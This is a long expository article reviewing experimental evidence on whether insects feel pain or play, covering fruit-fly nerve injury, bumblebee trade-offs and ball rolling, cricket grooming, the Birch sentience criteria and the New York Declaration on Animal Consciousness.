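Key and colleagues, who think flies lack the wiring for pain, were arguing against behavioral evidence, much of it from insects that researchers have injured or touched with something hot. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, which deals with crustaceans, suggests telling pain from nociception by asking what pain would add to a reflex. A withdrawal reflex only stops damage that is already happening, while pain should also help an animal avoid further damage and heal. The most useful experiments therefore look for responses that outlast the harmful stimulus or change with the animal's circumstances.

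### Flies that have lost a leg

After a nerve injury, some people feel pain from warmth or a light touch that would not normally hurt. Doctors call this allodynia, and it can last long after the wound has healed. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, looked for something similar in fruit flies.

Researchers cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies. At intervals over the next three weeks, they put the flies in groups of ten into a flat chamber on a hot plate and raised the temperature in steps from 25 to 42 °C. Someone who did not know which flies were injured then counted their jumps on video. Intact flies rarely jumped at 38 °C or below. At 42 °C, which can kill a fly within minutes, they each jumped about three times a minute.

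For the first two days after the injury, the injured flies behaved like intact flies. On day 5 they began to jump at 38 °C. The difference from intact flies was greatest by day 7 and was still there on day 21. At 42 °C they jumped no more than intact flies did, so the injury lowered the temperature at which they tried to escape but did not strengthen their response to dangerous heat. They also walked at normal speed, so it is unlikely that they jumped more because they were more active overall.

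A second laboratory has repeated the main result. In *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026) tested flies at 38 °C before the amputation and one and seven days after it. The flies again jumped more on day 7 but not on day 1. Some also rolled over or had what looked like seizures.

Ants seem to develop a similar sensitivity. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, ants sped up at 36 °C four days after losing the end of one leg, while uninjured ants did so only at 38 °C. The evidence is weaker than in flies, partly because ants have no obvious escape jump, so the researchers had to measure walking, which also depends on temperature in cold-blooded animals. Ants with a burned leg gave inconsistent results, probably because the burn made walking harder.

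### Lost inhibition in the nerve cord

Khuong and colleagues also worked out much of the mechanism. In an uninjured fly, neurons in the nerve cord suppress signals from the nociceptors by releasing the inhibitory transmitter GABA. After an amputation, the damaged sensory neurons overexcite these GABA neurons, which then self-destruct. Seven days after the injury, the part of the cord that serves the middle legs had lost about 40 percent of its GABA signal on both the injured and uninjured sides. With less inhibition, milder heat was enough to make the fly jump.

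Two experiments show that the lost inhibition causes the sensitivity. When the researchers made the GABA neurons produce a protein that blocks cell death, flies that lost a leg never became oversensitive. When they reduced a GABA receptor in the nociceptors of uninjured flies, the flies jumped at 38 °C. Prokhorenko and Smyth also found fewer GABA cells after amputation. They prevented most of the loss, and the extra jumping, by blocking calcium signals in astrocytes, which are support cells that surround neurons.

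People with chronic nerve pain can also lose GABA in the central nervous system, and in mice, destroying inhibitory neurons in the spinal cord is enough to cause allodynia. The fly shares part of a mechanism that contributes to human pain. But in people the pain depends on the brain, and the same loss of inhibition could make a reflex easier to trigger in an animal that feels nothing. Khuong and colleagues found the loss in the fly's nerve cord but not in its brain.

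They did find that the brain takes part in the escape. An electric shock to the leg of an intact fly activated an escape muscle, but not after they removed the head. They correctly conclude that the response is not a local reflex, but the experiment doesn't show what the brain contributes. The giant fiber and other neurons that trigger an escape start in the brain, so removing the head cuts the signal's path to the muscle even if the brain only passes the signal along.

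Other experiments suggest that the brain does more than this. According to Chittka Lab's *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, hungry flies jump away from extreme heat less readily than well-fed ones. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger no longer makes a difference, so the brain adjusts the escape to the fly's needs. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* describes an experiment in which fly larvae with ultraviolet burns rolled away from milder heat than usual. Disrupting the version of a heat-sensitive channel that is found mainly in brain neurons removed this extra sensitivity but left the normal response to heat. These results make it harder to dismiss sensitization as the work of the nerve cord alone, although brains do many things without any accompanying experience.

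### Bees that put up with heat for better sugar

A reflexive response to heat should depend only on the temperature, whatever else is available. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bees would tolerate more heat for better food.

Researchers let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, choose among four feeders. One pair always held a 40 percent sugar solution. The other pair held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. Colors distinguished the two pairs. Each bee first foraged with all four feeders at room temperature. After a break, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C and let the bee forage again.

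When all four feeders were equally sweet, the share of meals that bees took from the heated pair fell from about 50 percent to 30 percent. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees went to the hot ones. The bees had also learned what the colors meant. The average number of times they landed on a feeder without feeding fell from 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last.

The use of color separates this experiment from a simple contest between two reflexes. A bee that has to touch the heat and taste the sugar might respond to whichever signal is stronger, but these bees chose partly from memory, which requires the brain. The effect was modest, though. Bees prefer sweeter feeders even when nothing is hot, so the important result is that the sweetness of the alternative mattered more once the good feeders were hot, and that difference only just reached statistical significance.

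Gibbons and colleagues call the result consistent with a capacity for pain but not a formal proof of it. They cite other invertebrates that make trade-offs from direct experience, including hermit crabs, which tolerate stronger electric shocks before abandoning a shell they like. They also cite *C. elegans*, which Klein and Barron exclude from the animals with subjective experience. If a worm with 302 neurons can make a simple trade-off, the bees' use of learned cues is more informative than the trade-off itself.

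### Grooming a heated antenna

People often rub a stubbed toe, which makes it hurt less. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, looked for the same kind of behavior in bees. They touched one antenna with a soldering iron, either heated to 65 °C or unheated, or left both antennae alone, and then filmed each bee for 25 minutes.

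| Average seconds of grooming in the first two minutes | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Heated probe | 6.65 | 0.75 |
| Unheated probe | 1.19 | 0.55 |

Untouched bees groomed an antenna for 0.57 seconds on average. The heated bees therefore responded to more than the touch, and they directed the response to the right place after the probe had gone. A withdrawal reflex does neither. But the effect of the heat was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed a touched antenna more than the other one whether or not the probe had been hot. The probe also left no lasting wound, because the researchers chose a temperature that does no long-term harm.

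The main difficulty is that insects can aim their grooming without a brain. *Grooming Behavior as a Mechanism of Insect Disease Defense* describes headless flies that still scratch at an irritated spot, as do locusts whose connections to the brain have been cut. Gibbons and colleagues answer that signals from a bee's antenna go directly to its brain, so the brain must be involved when a bee grooms its antenna. That answers the objection that the grooming is a nerve cord reflex, but the brain has reflexes too, such as the antennal grooming that Shiu and colleagues modeled. If a hot probe leaves an antenna's sensors active for two minutes, a similar circuit could explain the bee's grooming.

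*Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reported a clearer result in 2026. Thomas White of the University of Sydney and his colleagues gave each cricket all three treatments, and the people involved did not know which one it had received. Smithsonian magazine's *Can insects feel pain?* reports that the study used 80 crickets and five seconds of contact, at the same temperature as in the bee study. The crickets groomed the heated antenna about twice as often as after the other treatments and for roughly four times as long, according to Newser's *Crickets show pain response*. The grooming tapered off over several minutes, and stressful surroundings did not affect it. This is good evidence that the effect is real and not limited to bees, but a slowly fading signal from the antenna would also produce grooming that tapers off.

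### Eight criteria for pain

No single experiment can settle the matter, so some researchers combine different kinds of evidence. In 2021 a team led by Birch proposed eight criteria for judging whether an animal is sentient, and the British government used the team's report when it recognized octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient in a 2022 law. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) defines the criteria and reports which ones adult flies meet. The last column of the table gives the results for the order that includes bees, wasps and ants.

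| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Adult flies | Adult bees, wasps and ants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Sensory neurons that respond to harmful stimuli | Met | Met |
| Integrative brain regions | Brain areas that combine information from several senses | Met | Met |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from nociceptors to those areas | Met | Not established |
| Analgesia | Its own chemicals, or drugs, change its response to harm | Met | Not established |
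| Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against reward | Met | Met |
| Flexible self-protection | Tends, guards or grooms the injured place | Not established | Met since the 2024 bee study |
| Associative learning | Learns new ways to avoid harm, beyond getting used to it or becoming sensitized | Met | Met |
| Analgesia preference | Seeks out painkillers when injured | Not established | Not established |

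Flies therefore meet six criteria. Bees and their relatives met four in 2022 and now meet five. The framework counts five or more as "strong evidence" and three or four as "substantial evidence". Cockroaches also meet six. Butterflies and crickets met three, and beetles met two. The new cricket study should raise the crickets' score to four.

These scores partly reflect how much work biologists have done on each animal, and the fly's nervous system is exceptionally well studied, so they do not mean that a fly is more likely to feel pain than a bee. Meghan Barrett, a coauthor of the review, explained in a reply to readers of its *Short research summary* that a low confidence rating meant missing or poor evidence, not evidence that an insect lacked the trait. The review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion. Fischer and colleagues mention one negative study, in which members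 of the bees' order showed no preference for painkillers.

Khuong's injured flies do not neatly fit any of the eight criteria. The associative learning criterion explicitly requires more than sensitization, and the experiment measured escape from heat, not care of the wound. Flies meet the learning criterion in other experiments. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* describes flies that avoided an odor after a single pairing with electric shock and still avoided it a day later. Flies can also learn when a gap separates the warning from the shock, which requires them to retain some trace of the warning.

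The criteria also overlap. An animal can't have pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions without having both, so the first three criteria are not three independent pieces of evidence. A score for a whole order is also often based on a few species. Most species in the bees' order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps, but most of the data come from large social bees and wasps.

A more serious objection is that people and animals that presumably feel nothing also meet some of the criteria. Unconscious people have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and pathways between them, and they respond to painkillers. Rats without their upper brains protect an injured body part, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Together, these cases meet all of the six criteria that flies meet except motivational trade-offs.

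The objection is less damaging than it looks, because an unconscious patient will be able to feel pain again on waking, so their nociceptors and pathways can still be signs of a capacity for pain. The cases of learning and self-protection are harder to answer, though anyone who accepts Merker's theory may doubt that an animal feels nothing just because it has lost its upper brain. Fischer and colleagues accept that meeting five criteria does not prove sentience, and note that no supporter of the framework has claimed that meeting them raises the probability above any particular value, such as 50 percent. They defend the threshold as a guide to caution, and point out that the United States extended some legal protection to birds in 1970, when birds would have met only three criteria. This argument is about how much evidence justifies protecting an animal, and does not strengthen the evidence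 for pain.

### Insects that carry on after injury

Entomologists long thought that insects behaved as if injuries did not hurt. A 1984 review by Eisemann and colleagues argued against insect pain partly on these grounds. Gibbons and colleagues recount in their grooming study that people have often reported injured insects walking, feeding or mating as before, without protecting the wound. The best-known story is of the male praying mantis, which keeps mating while the female eats him.

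This is evidence against pain. If pain exists to make animals rest and protect an injury, an injured animal that behaves as before either lacks pain or has a kind that does not have this effect. But the reports are mostly anecdotes, without measurements or uninjured animals for comparison. The mantis story also leaves out that males often fight hard to avoid being eaten, as Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness* notes.

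More careful measurements have had mixed results. In the ant study, 43 percent of ants with a burned leg limped 20 minutes after anesthesia, compared with 3 percent of ants that the researchers had only handled. However, the people scoring the limp knew which ants were burned. Limping may also be purely mechanical, since a damaged leg works badly whether or not it hurts. Ants that had lost part of a leg walked about as well as uninjured ones.

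The flies in Khuong's experiment also walked normally after losing a leg, yet for weeks they tried to escape from heat that had not bothered them before. Normal walking is therefore poor evidence that an injury has no lasting effect on an insect, although it counts against the idea that the injury hurts with every step.

Another reply is that an animal may suppress pain when it has something more urgent to do, as mammals can during a fight. The hungry flies that jumped less from heat show that insects can at least reduce their response to harm. But suppression could explain almost any case of apparent indifference unless researchers specify when it should stop. Researchers could test this better by following injured insects once they have eaten and are safe, and measuring whether they start to rest or protect the injury.

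### The same behavior without feeling

These results are also compatible with a simpler account in which insects feel nothing. In that account, a damaged nerve cord sends stronger signals, so the fly jumps sooner. A bee's brain gives each feeder a value, subtracts something for heat and picks the highest total. An irritated antenna keeps a grooming circuit active. A nervous system could do all of this without conscious experience, just as the simulated fly in Minnick and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid an odor from a punishment signal that the program switched on.

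Some behavior that looks like suffering occurs in animals whose bodies are disconnected from the brain. After repeated shocks it cannot escape, an animal may stop trying to get away even when it could. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and in a person it would look like despair. Chittka and colleagues report that researchers have produced it in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. They accept that it is not necessarily evidence of sentience. However, antidepressants relieve it in some intact insects, and they doubt that the drugs would do the same in these animals.

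Researchers disagree in similar ways about behavior that certainly needs a brain. After a simulated predator attack, bees are slower to accept an ambiguous signal that might mean food. After an unexpected drop of sugar, they accept such a signal faster, as an optimistic person might. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar may only have made the bees more motivated to feed. Chittka and colleagues object that motivation is itself a mental state, so this suggestion replaces one emotional explanation with another. But a state can make an animal seek food without being felt, so the objection does not show that the bees felt anything.

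A July 2026 study of bumblebees separated motivation from something closer to enjoyment. *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the bees repeatedly stuck out their tongues after tasting sugar, but wiped their tongues and shook their heads after salty or bitter drops. Once heat had dehydrated them, they responded to salty water as they had to sugar. Endocannabinoids, which increase the pleasure of eating in mammals, increased the tongue movements, while dopamine made the bees seek food more without increasing those movements. So the tongue movements do not simply measure how much a bee wants to eat, though the systems behind wanting food and behind the tongue movements could both work without conscious experience. Ralph Adolphs of the California Institute of Technology thought the study showed that bees evaluate tastes flexibly, but not that they feel pleasure.

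A weakness of the simpler account is that it extends easily to any animal that cannot speak, including a mouse, yet most people who accept it for insects do not accept it for mice. They can defend this by noting that a mouse's brain is much more like the brains of humans, who can report pain. The argument then returns from behavior to which features of a brain matter, and theories such as Merker's and Key's disagree about that.

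Behavior could provide better evidence than it has so far. Khuong and colleagues measured how flies responded when the floor became warm, which doesn't show whether an injured fly is in an unpleasant state at a comfortable temperature. If injured flies learned to prefer a place where they had received a painkiller, and uninjured flies did not, relief from such a state would be a natural explanation. Researchers would have to rule out sedation and changes in movement, and someone could still argue that the flies didn't feel the relief. But the preference would be harder to explain as a more sensitive escape reflex. The 2022 review found almost no research of this kind on any insect.

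## Flies on a carousel and bees with balls

The pain experiments test for bad experiences. An animal that has those might have good ones too, and biologists who look for enjoyment often look for play. Two research groups have reported something like play in insects, one in fruit flies that rode a spinning disk and the other in bumblebees that rolled wooden balls.

### What counts as play

Both groups used the same five criteria, which come largely from the behavioral scientist Gordon Burghardt:

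1. The behavior has no obvious immediate use, such as getting food, a mate or shelter.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself, so the animal doesn't need another reward to do it.
3. Its movements differ from those the animal uses for practical purposes.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in the rigid way that a caged bear paces.
5. The animal starts it when relaxed.

The last two exclude the repetitive movements of stressed captive animals, which can also look pointless.

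### The carousel

In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) gave flies the chance to be moved passively. Each fly lived alone for 3 to 14 days under a glass dome about a centimeter high, with food, water, open floor and a disk. The disk spun constantly for 95 flies and stayed still for another 95. The dome was too low for a fly to reach the disk by flying. Software tracked each fly's position on video.

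Many flies avoided the spinning disk, but others visited it repeatedly and for long periods. The journalist Christie Wilcox, who covered an early version of the study in 2023, reported that some flies spent at least 5 percent of their time on it, or 72 minutes a day. Most flies fell between these two groups. Visits lasted up to five minutes, according to other press coverage at the time.

In another test, two disks spun alternately for five minutes each, and some flies went back and forth to whichever one was moving. A fly that just liked to rest in a particular spot would not do this, so the test is good evidence that the movement attracted them.

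The visits also seem to have been deliberate. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), the researchers could distinguish flies that walked onto the disk from flies that landed on it after an uncoordinated jump. The accidental visits were mainly by flies that otherwise avoided the disk. Quaglia, in *The Inner Lives of Fruit Flies*, reports that some flies came back the next day and the day after, even though the disk had thrown them off.

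### The balls

The bee study began with a chance observation in an earlier experiment, where researchers had trained bumblebees to roll balls for a reward. They noticed that bees also rolled balls that lay in the tunnel to their food, for no apparent benefit. *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this was play.

For three hours a day over 18 days, 45 bees from one colony could walk along a clear, straight path from their nest to a feeding area with unlimited sugar solution and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls, each 15 millimeters across, lay on one side of the path, and nine balls on the other side were stuck to the floor. The researchers counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds.

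The bees rolled balls 910 times in total. Individual bees rolled them between 1 and 117 times. Before their first roll, bees entered the area with loose balls and the area with fixed balls about equally often. Afterward, they entered the loose-ball area 32.6 times on average and the fixed-ball area 21.1 times.

Bees rolled the most balls between three and seven days after emerging as adults. The later decline might only have reflected the balls' lost novelty, so the researchers then tested 46 workers of different ages. Bees that were at most three days old at the start rolled 11 balls on average, and bees more than ten days old rolled 4, so the decline was at least partly due to age. Males and females rolled about the same number of balls at their peak, but males rolled each one for longer (4.8 seconds against 1.7). Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that males had more free time because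 they don't collect food for the colony.

A third experiment tested whether rolling was a reward in itself. On the way to their food, 42 female bees passed through a blue chamber or a yellow one, which the researchers swapped every 20 minutes. The chamber of one color always held loose balls, and the other was always empty. After two days, each bee chose between the two colors with no balls in either chamber. Bees tended to choose yellow whatever their training, but the training shifted their choices toward the color that had come with balls.

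This is how researchers test whether a rat finds something rewarding. But the comparison chamber was empty, so the bees might have learned to like a place with objects in it, whether or not they could roll them. Their preference for loose balls over fixed ones in the first experiment makes that less likely.

### How well the insects meet the criteria

| Criterion | Bees with balls | Flies on the disk |
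|---|---|---|
| No immediate use | Balls never gave access to food | Riding gave no food or water |
| Voluntary or rewarding | Clear path past the balls; learned preference for the ball color | Deliberate entries; some flies followed the spinning from disk to disk |
| Different in form | No feeding, mating or stinging movements | Being carried in circles is not normal fly behavior |
| Repeated but not rigid | Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and went in many directions | Repeated visits, with large differences between flies |
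| Relaxed | Unlimited food, no handling, colony nearby | Food and water, but no company for days |

Galpayage Dona and colleagues ruled out several practical explanations for the ball rolling. Bees never extended their mouthparts toward the balls, as they would toward a flower. They didn't seem to be clearing the way either, since they sometimes rolled balls toward the path and kept rolling after reaching a wall. Males rolled balls 330 times without making mating movements, and all 16 mating attempts the researchers saw were with female bees. Bees also didn't get faster at rolling balls with practice, as they do at handling flowers.

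The case for the flies is weaker on the fifth criterion. The bee researchers avoided isolating their animals because isolation can disrupt normal bee behavior, but each fly spent up to two weeks alone under glass. Leipzig University, where the carousel work took place, describes the setting as stress-free, and isolation may matter less to a fly than to a bee. But the flies had little else to do in a bare dome. Galpayage Dona and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about their bees, which may have rolled balls because the laboratory lacked the stimulation of a natural environment.

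The carousel visits might also be a reflex, since flies tend to turn with a moving pattern such as a spinning disk. But a reflex that all flies share doesn't easily explain why some sought out the disk while others turned around at its edge. It is reasonable to call the behavior play-like in both insects, with more confidence for the bees.

### From play to pleasure

Biologists link play to good feelings because play brings no immediate benefit, so something else must motivate the animal. In mammals, they usually take this to be enjoyment. The effects of stress fit that view. Rodents play less when they are hungry or smell a predator, and captive Japanese macaques handled stones less after a medical examination. Galpayage Dona and colleagues reason the same way when they suggest that rolling balls has "actual hedonic value" for bees.

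People can confirm that play is fun, and mammals' brains are enough like human ones that it is plausibly fun for a rat or a dog too. For insects, the conclusion rests on the criteria for play, none of which measures pleasure. One criterion is that the activity is rewarding, which researchers judge by whether the animal repeats it and learns to prefer places associated with it. The mushroom body could produce both effects by strengthening or weakening the right connections. The bees' learned color preference shows that something about the balls acted as a reward, as sugar would, but it doesn't show whether the bees felt anything.

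The researchers differ on whether the flies were having fun. Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona told Wilcox that the flies met every criterion for play, but that whether they were having fun was "the next question". Burghardt saw no reason invertebrates could not feel something like what people feel on a roller coaster. Wolf Huetteroth, who led the fly study, hesitated to say the flies were having fun in Wilcox's article, but Quaglia reports that he thinks their behavior clearly suggests enjoyment.

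Huetteroth planned to look for activity in neurons responsible for enjoyment while flies ride the carousel. Finding it could confirm that riding is rewarding and show which circuit makes it so. But researchers identify reward neurons in flies mainly by their effects, such as making a fly approach an odor, so their activity would not be a more direct sign of pleasure than the approach itself.

A better test might separate wanting from liking, as the 2026 study of bees' tongue movements tried to do for tastes. A bee's choice of chamber shows only that it wants to go there. Researchers would have evidence of something closer to enjoyment if they found a reaction that accompanied both sugar and ball rolling, and that drugs could alter without affecting how often bees sought out the balls.

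### What spinning might be good for

Triphan and colleagues propose that flies could benefit from the carousel without enjoying it. Like any moving animal, a fly has to distinguish its own movement from movement it did not cause, which is the problem Merker's theory starts from. The carousel gives a fly exafferent stimulation, meaning sensations caused by outside forces. The researchers suggest that this helps the fly's brain improve its internal model of the body and combine information from different senses.

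The proposal doesn't rule out enjoyment. Sugar is nourishing and also tastes good, and evolution may have made useful movement pleasant in the same way. But the proposal weakens the argument from play, which relies on the behavior having no obvious purpose. If passive movement trains the senses, flies could have evolved to seek it out even if they feel nothing.

Rolling balls might similarly be practice for the bees. They roll the most balls at about the age when their mushroom bodies change most with experience, and an adult bee needs skillful legs to get nectar and pollen out of flowers. Galpayage Dona and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether ball rolling improves flower handling or mating later.

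The body-sensing proposal is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why many flies avoid such useful training. Perhaps they get enough from walking, or the risk of being thrown off outweighs the benefit. Leipzig University's project page describes a plan to compare the courtship success of males that have and haven't used the carousel. Greater success among the riders would support the idea that riding is useful, but neither outcome would show whether the flies enjoyed it.

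### Flies that prefer a ball that stays still

Another experiment shows how far researchers can explain an insect's interest in objects without mentioning pleasure. In *Drosophila learn to prefer immobile spherical objects through repeated physical interaction*, Iwasaki, Kawano and colleagues (2025) gave flies plastic balls almost as wide as a fly is long and about ten times as heavy as a fly. Iwasaki explains in *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball* that flies do not seek out an object that has no attractive smell or taste. The researchers therefore steered each fly to a ball repeatedly by projecting a rotating pinwheel around it, because flies reflexively turn with the pattern.

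At first the flies mostly ignored the balls. Later they grabbed them with their front legs and threw them, or walked on them to make them roll. In *Fly ball!*, Pattison reports nearly 30,000 interactions by 48 male flies. Given a movable ball and a fixed one that looked almost identical, the flies came to prefer the fixed one, whereas the bees preferred the movable one.

The researchers then silenced hΔ neurons in the fan-shaped body of the central complex. Silencing some types weakened the preference for fixed balls. It also changed how the flies handled the balls and how closely they followed the pinwheel, so part of the effect may have come from poorer steering. The experiment identifies cells that the preference depends on, but doesn't show how touching a ball leads to a decision to return to it. In *Object learning*, a commentary on the study, Huetteroth (2025) notes how little anyone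 knows about that step.

The behavior doesn't meet the criteria for play, though Pattison calls it "play-like". The flies did not approach the balls voluntarily, and they were probably not relaxed. He Yang and Yoshinori Aso, who reviewed the preprint, point out that the flies walked for about 18 hours without food or water until they died. Some of the changes in their behavior might therefore reflect hunger or exhaustion rather than learning. According to another review, the flies may have disliked the pinwheel, which switched off only near a ball, and stayed with the ball to escape it.

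Yang and Aso also offer a simpler explanation for the preference. A moving ball may make a fly jump, and jumping may itself act as a punishment. They cite *Avoidance engages dopaminergic punishment in Drosophila* (Amin, Stone and colleagues, 2025), which found that making flies move backward engages the brain's negative signals. The flies might then have learned to avoid a place where they kept jumping, without learning anything about the ball.

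A 2026 preprint, *Object manipulation and affordance learning in Drosophila*, reports that flies can learn to push small balls without explicit reward. Experience with one ball made them start pushing a second one sooner, while early experience with an immovable ball delayed pushing. This learning depended on dopamine neurons and the mushroom bodies. Flies can evidently use the mushroom bodies to learn from the results of their own actions as well as from sugar and shocks. This makes it easier to see how riding a disk or rolling a ball could become rewarding.

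### Play in simulated flies

None of the simulated flies described so far, including those that "play" Doom and Beat Saber, has shown unrewarded behavior of this kind that varies between individuals. Simulations of fly larvae concentrate on practical behavior. The model in Sakagiannis, Jürgensen and Nawrot's *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* (2026), for example, combines crawling, odor tracking and associative learning.

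The simulated flies of Minnick and colleagues have only smell and vision, so they would not sense their bodies being carried around on a disk. Because the program controls when a fly learns, no activity can become rewarding in itself. The flies also all share the same wiring, so they have none of the lasting individual differences that separated flies that sought out the carousel from flies that avoided it.

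Builders could give the model senses that register passive movement, use connectomes from several flies, and let the network's own dopamine neurons control learning. If some of the simulated flies then kept returning to a spinning disk that nobody had programmed them to value, researchers could trace which connections made those flies return when others didn't. The result would be less informative if the builders had included a rule that rewards unexpected motion, because that rule alone could produce the visits.

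## The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness

Much of the research on pain and play in insects is less than ten years old. In 2024 the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo tried to find out how far work of this kind had changed expert opinion. They drafted a short statement with 39 scholars, as Andrews explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, and released it at New York University on 19 April. The first signatories included Andrew Barron, Lars Chittka, Robert Elwood and Gordon Burghardt, as well as prominent researchers on human consciousness such as Christof Koch, Anil Seth and David Chalmers. By January 2025 there were 536, according to Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*

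### Three statements

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) consists of three claims:

1. There is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to birds and to mammals other than humans.
2. The evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives.
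3. Where that possibility exists, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

By "conscious" the organizers mean sentient, so the declaration does not credit any animal with self-awareness or reasoning.

The first two claims differ in how much evidence they require. For mammals and birds, the organizers think many separate lines of evidence point the same way, though none is conclusive. For insects, they claim only that the chance that they have experiences is high enough to justify more research and some attention to their welfare. Someone who thinks flies probably feel nothing could therefore sign the declaration, just as a doctor may order a test for a serious disease that the patient probably doesn't have. The words "at least" also allow for signatories who are much more confident.

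Some press coverage omitted this distinction. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024), presents a possibility as a finding.

The main change from the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness was the inclusion of insects. According to Klein and Barron, the earlier declaration recognized consciousness in mammals and birds and allowed for it in "many other creatures, including octopuses".

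### The insect findings

The organizers published a supporting document with ten examples of recent research. Two concern insects, one the study of bumblebees that rolled wooden balls and the other about sleep in fruit flies. Researchers induced two kinds of sleep in flies, quiet sleep, in which brain activity drops, and active sleep, in which it continues although the fly lies still. They think quiet sleep regulates metabolism and stress, while active sleep supports learning and other mental functions. A separate study found that flies sleep less when they live alone. The document also briefly lists bees among animals that weigh one need against another.

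This selection of evidence is thin. The sleep studies show that a fly's brain has distinct internal states, but they fall well short of showing that the fly experiences any of them. The isolation finding also gives more reason to doubt that the solitary flies on the carousel were relaxed. The case for sentience in flies rests more on the pain research, which the document omits.

### Weighing markers

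The declaration's organizers, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025), set out their method in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, published in *Science*. A researcher picks one kind of experience, such as feeling pain or seeing an object, identifies markers that go with it in people, and checks whether another species has them. This does not require starting from a theory of what produces consciousness. Each marker raises or lowers confidence that the species has the experience, as a symptom does for a disease. According to York University's summary of the essay, the organizers also want more research on other experiences, such as joy.

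How much a marker counts as evidence of consciousness depends on the animal or system that has it. According to SciTechDaily, the essay uses language as its example. What a person says is excellent evidence of what they experience, but language alone is weak evidence in a system that isn't human, because language models also produce fluent sentences.

Birch had already explained in 2020 why a list of similarities isn't enough. He considered the rule that if pain causes a certain behavior in people, we may assume it does so in animals unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Pain causes people to learn to avoid harmful stimuli, but nematodes also learn to avoid them, as do rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. To exclude such cases, a researcher has to decide which differences between nervous systems matter, and that requires at least some theory of consciousness.

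### The theory-light approach

Birch proposed making as few theoretical assumptions as possible. His "facilitation hypothesis" is that a cluster of mental abilities is easier to use on something perceived consciously than on something perceived unconsciously. Supporters of most theories could accept this, whether they think consciousness depends on the cortex or the midbrain. The hypothesis does rule out the view that experience has no effect on thought.

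He suggested three abilities as candidates for the cluster:

| Ability | Evidence from people | Evidence from bees |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning: linking two events separated by a gap | People learned to blink at the right moment after a tone only if they had noticed that a puff of air followed it | Honeybees linked an odor to sugar that came about five seconds later, but did not show that they had learned the interval |
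| Rapid reversal learning: adjusting quickly when a rule flips | People adjusted within 100 trials only if they consciously saw the arrows that served as cues | Well documented |
| Cross-modal learning: linking different senses | Experiments disagree about whether it requires awareness | Bumblebees trained on a pattern of scent later preferred the same pattern when they saw it |

In the human experiments, people who weren't aware of the link between a tone and a puff of air could still learn it when the two overlapped, but they could not learn to time their response when a gap separated the tone from the puff. Flies can connect a warning with a shock that comes later, but to match the human result they would also have to time their response.

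Finding all three abilities in bees would not show that bees are conscious, because a critic could say that bees use them unconsciously. Birch's next step is to try to make the bee's perception unconscious. Researchers can do this in people by masking, for example by flashing a second image so soon after the first that the viewer never notices the first. The first image still affects what the viewer does, but there are some abilities the viewer can no longer use on it.

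A bee can't report whether it noticed an image, so Birch proposes testing trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning together. If a procedure disabled all three but left simpler learning intact, this would be evidence both that the procedure had masked the image and that the three abilities depend on conscious perception in bees, as they seem to in people.

A skeptic could reply that masking weakens a signal, which would disrupt the hardest tasks first in any nervous system, conscious or not. Researchers would need to show that bees can still do equally difficult tasks outside the cluster. Still, the proposal is more demanding than a checklist because it predicts a specific pattern that bees might not show. When Birch wrote, nobody had used masking to test the cluster in bees, and he declined to take a side. His support for a "realistic possibility" four years later is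 consistent with that.

### Whether anyone can check the markers

In The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objects that the declaration defines consciousness as experience but relies on evidence of flexible behavior, which can occur without experience. People with blindsight avoid obstacles that they say they can't see, and insects without heads show some signs of learning. Lau would like to believe that birds and other mammals have experiences, but he calls the findings far from definitive. He thinks the phrase "strong scientific support" wrongly implies that researchers can already measure such experiences, and he worries that a premature consensus would discourage work on better measures.

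Birch told Lau that experience and flexible behavior are different concepts but may be the same in practice, or at least closely related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* makes a similar point with fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, but a fever is still evidence of influenza.

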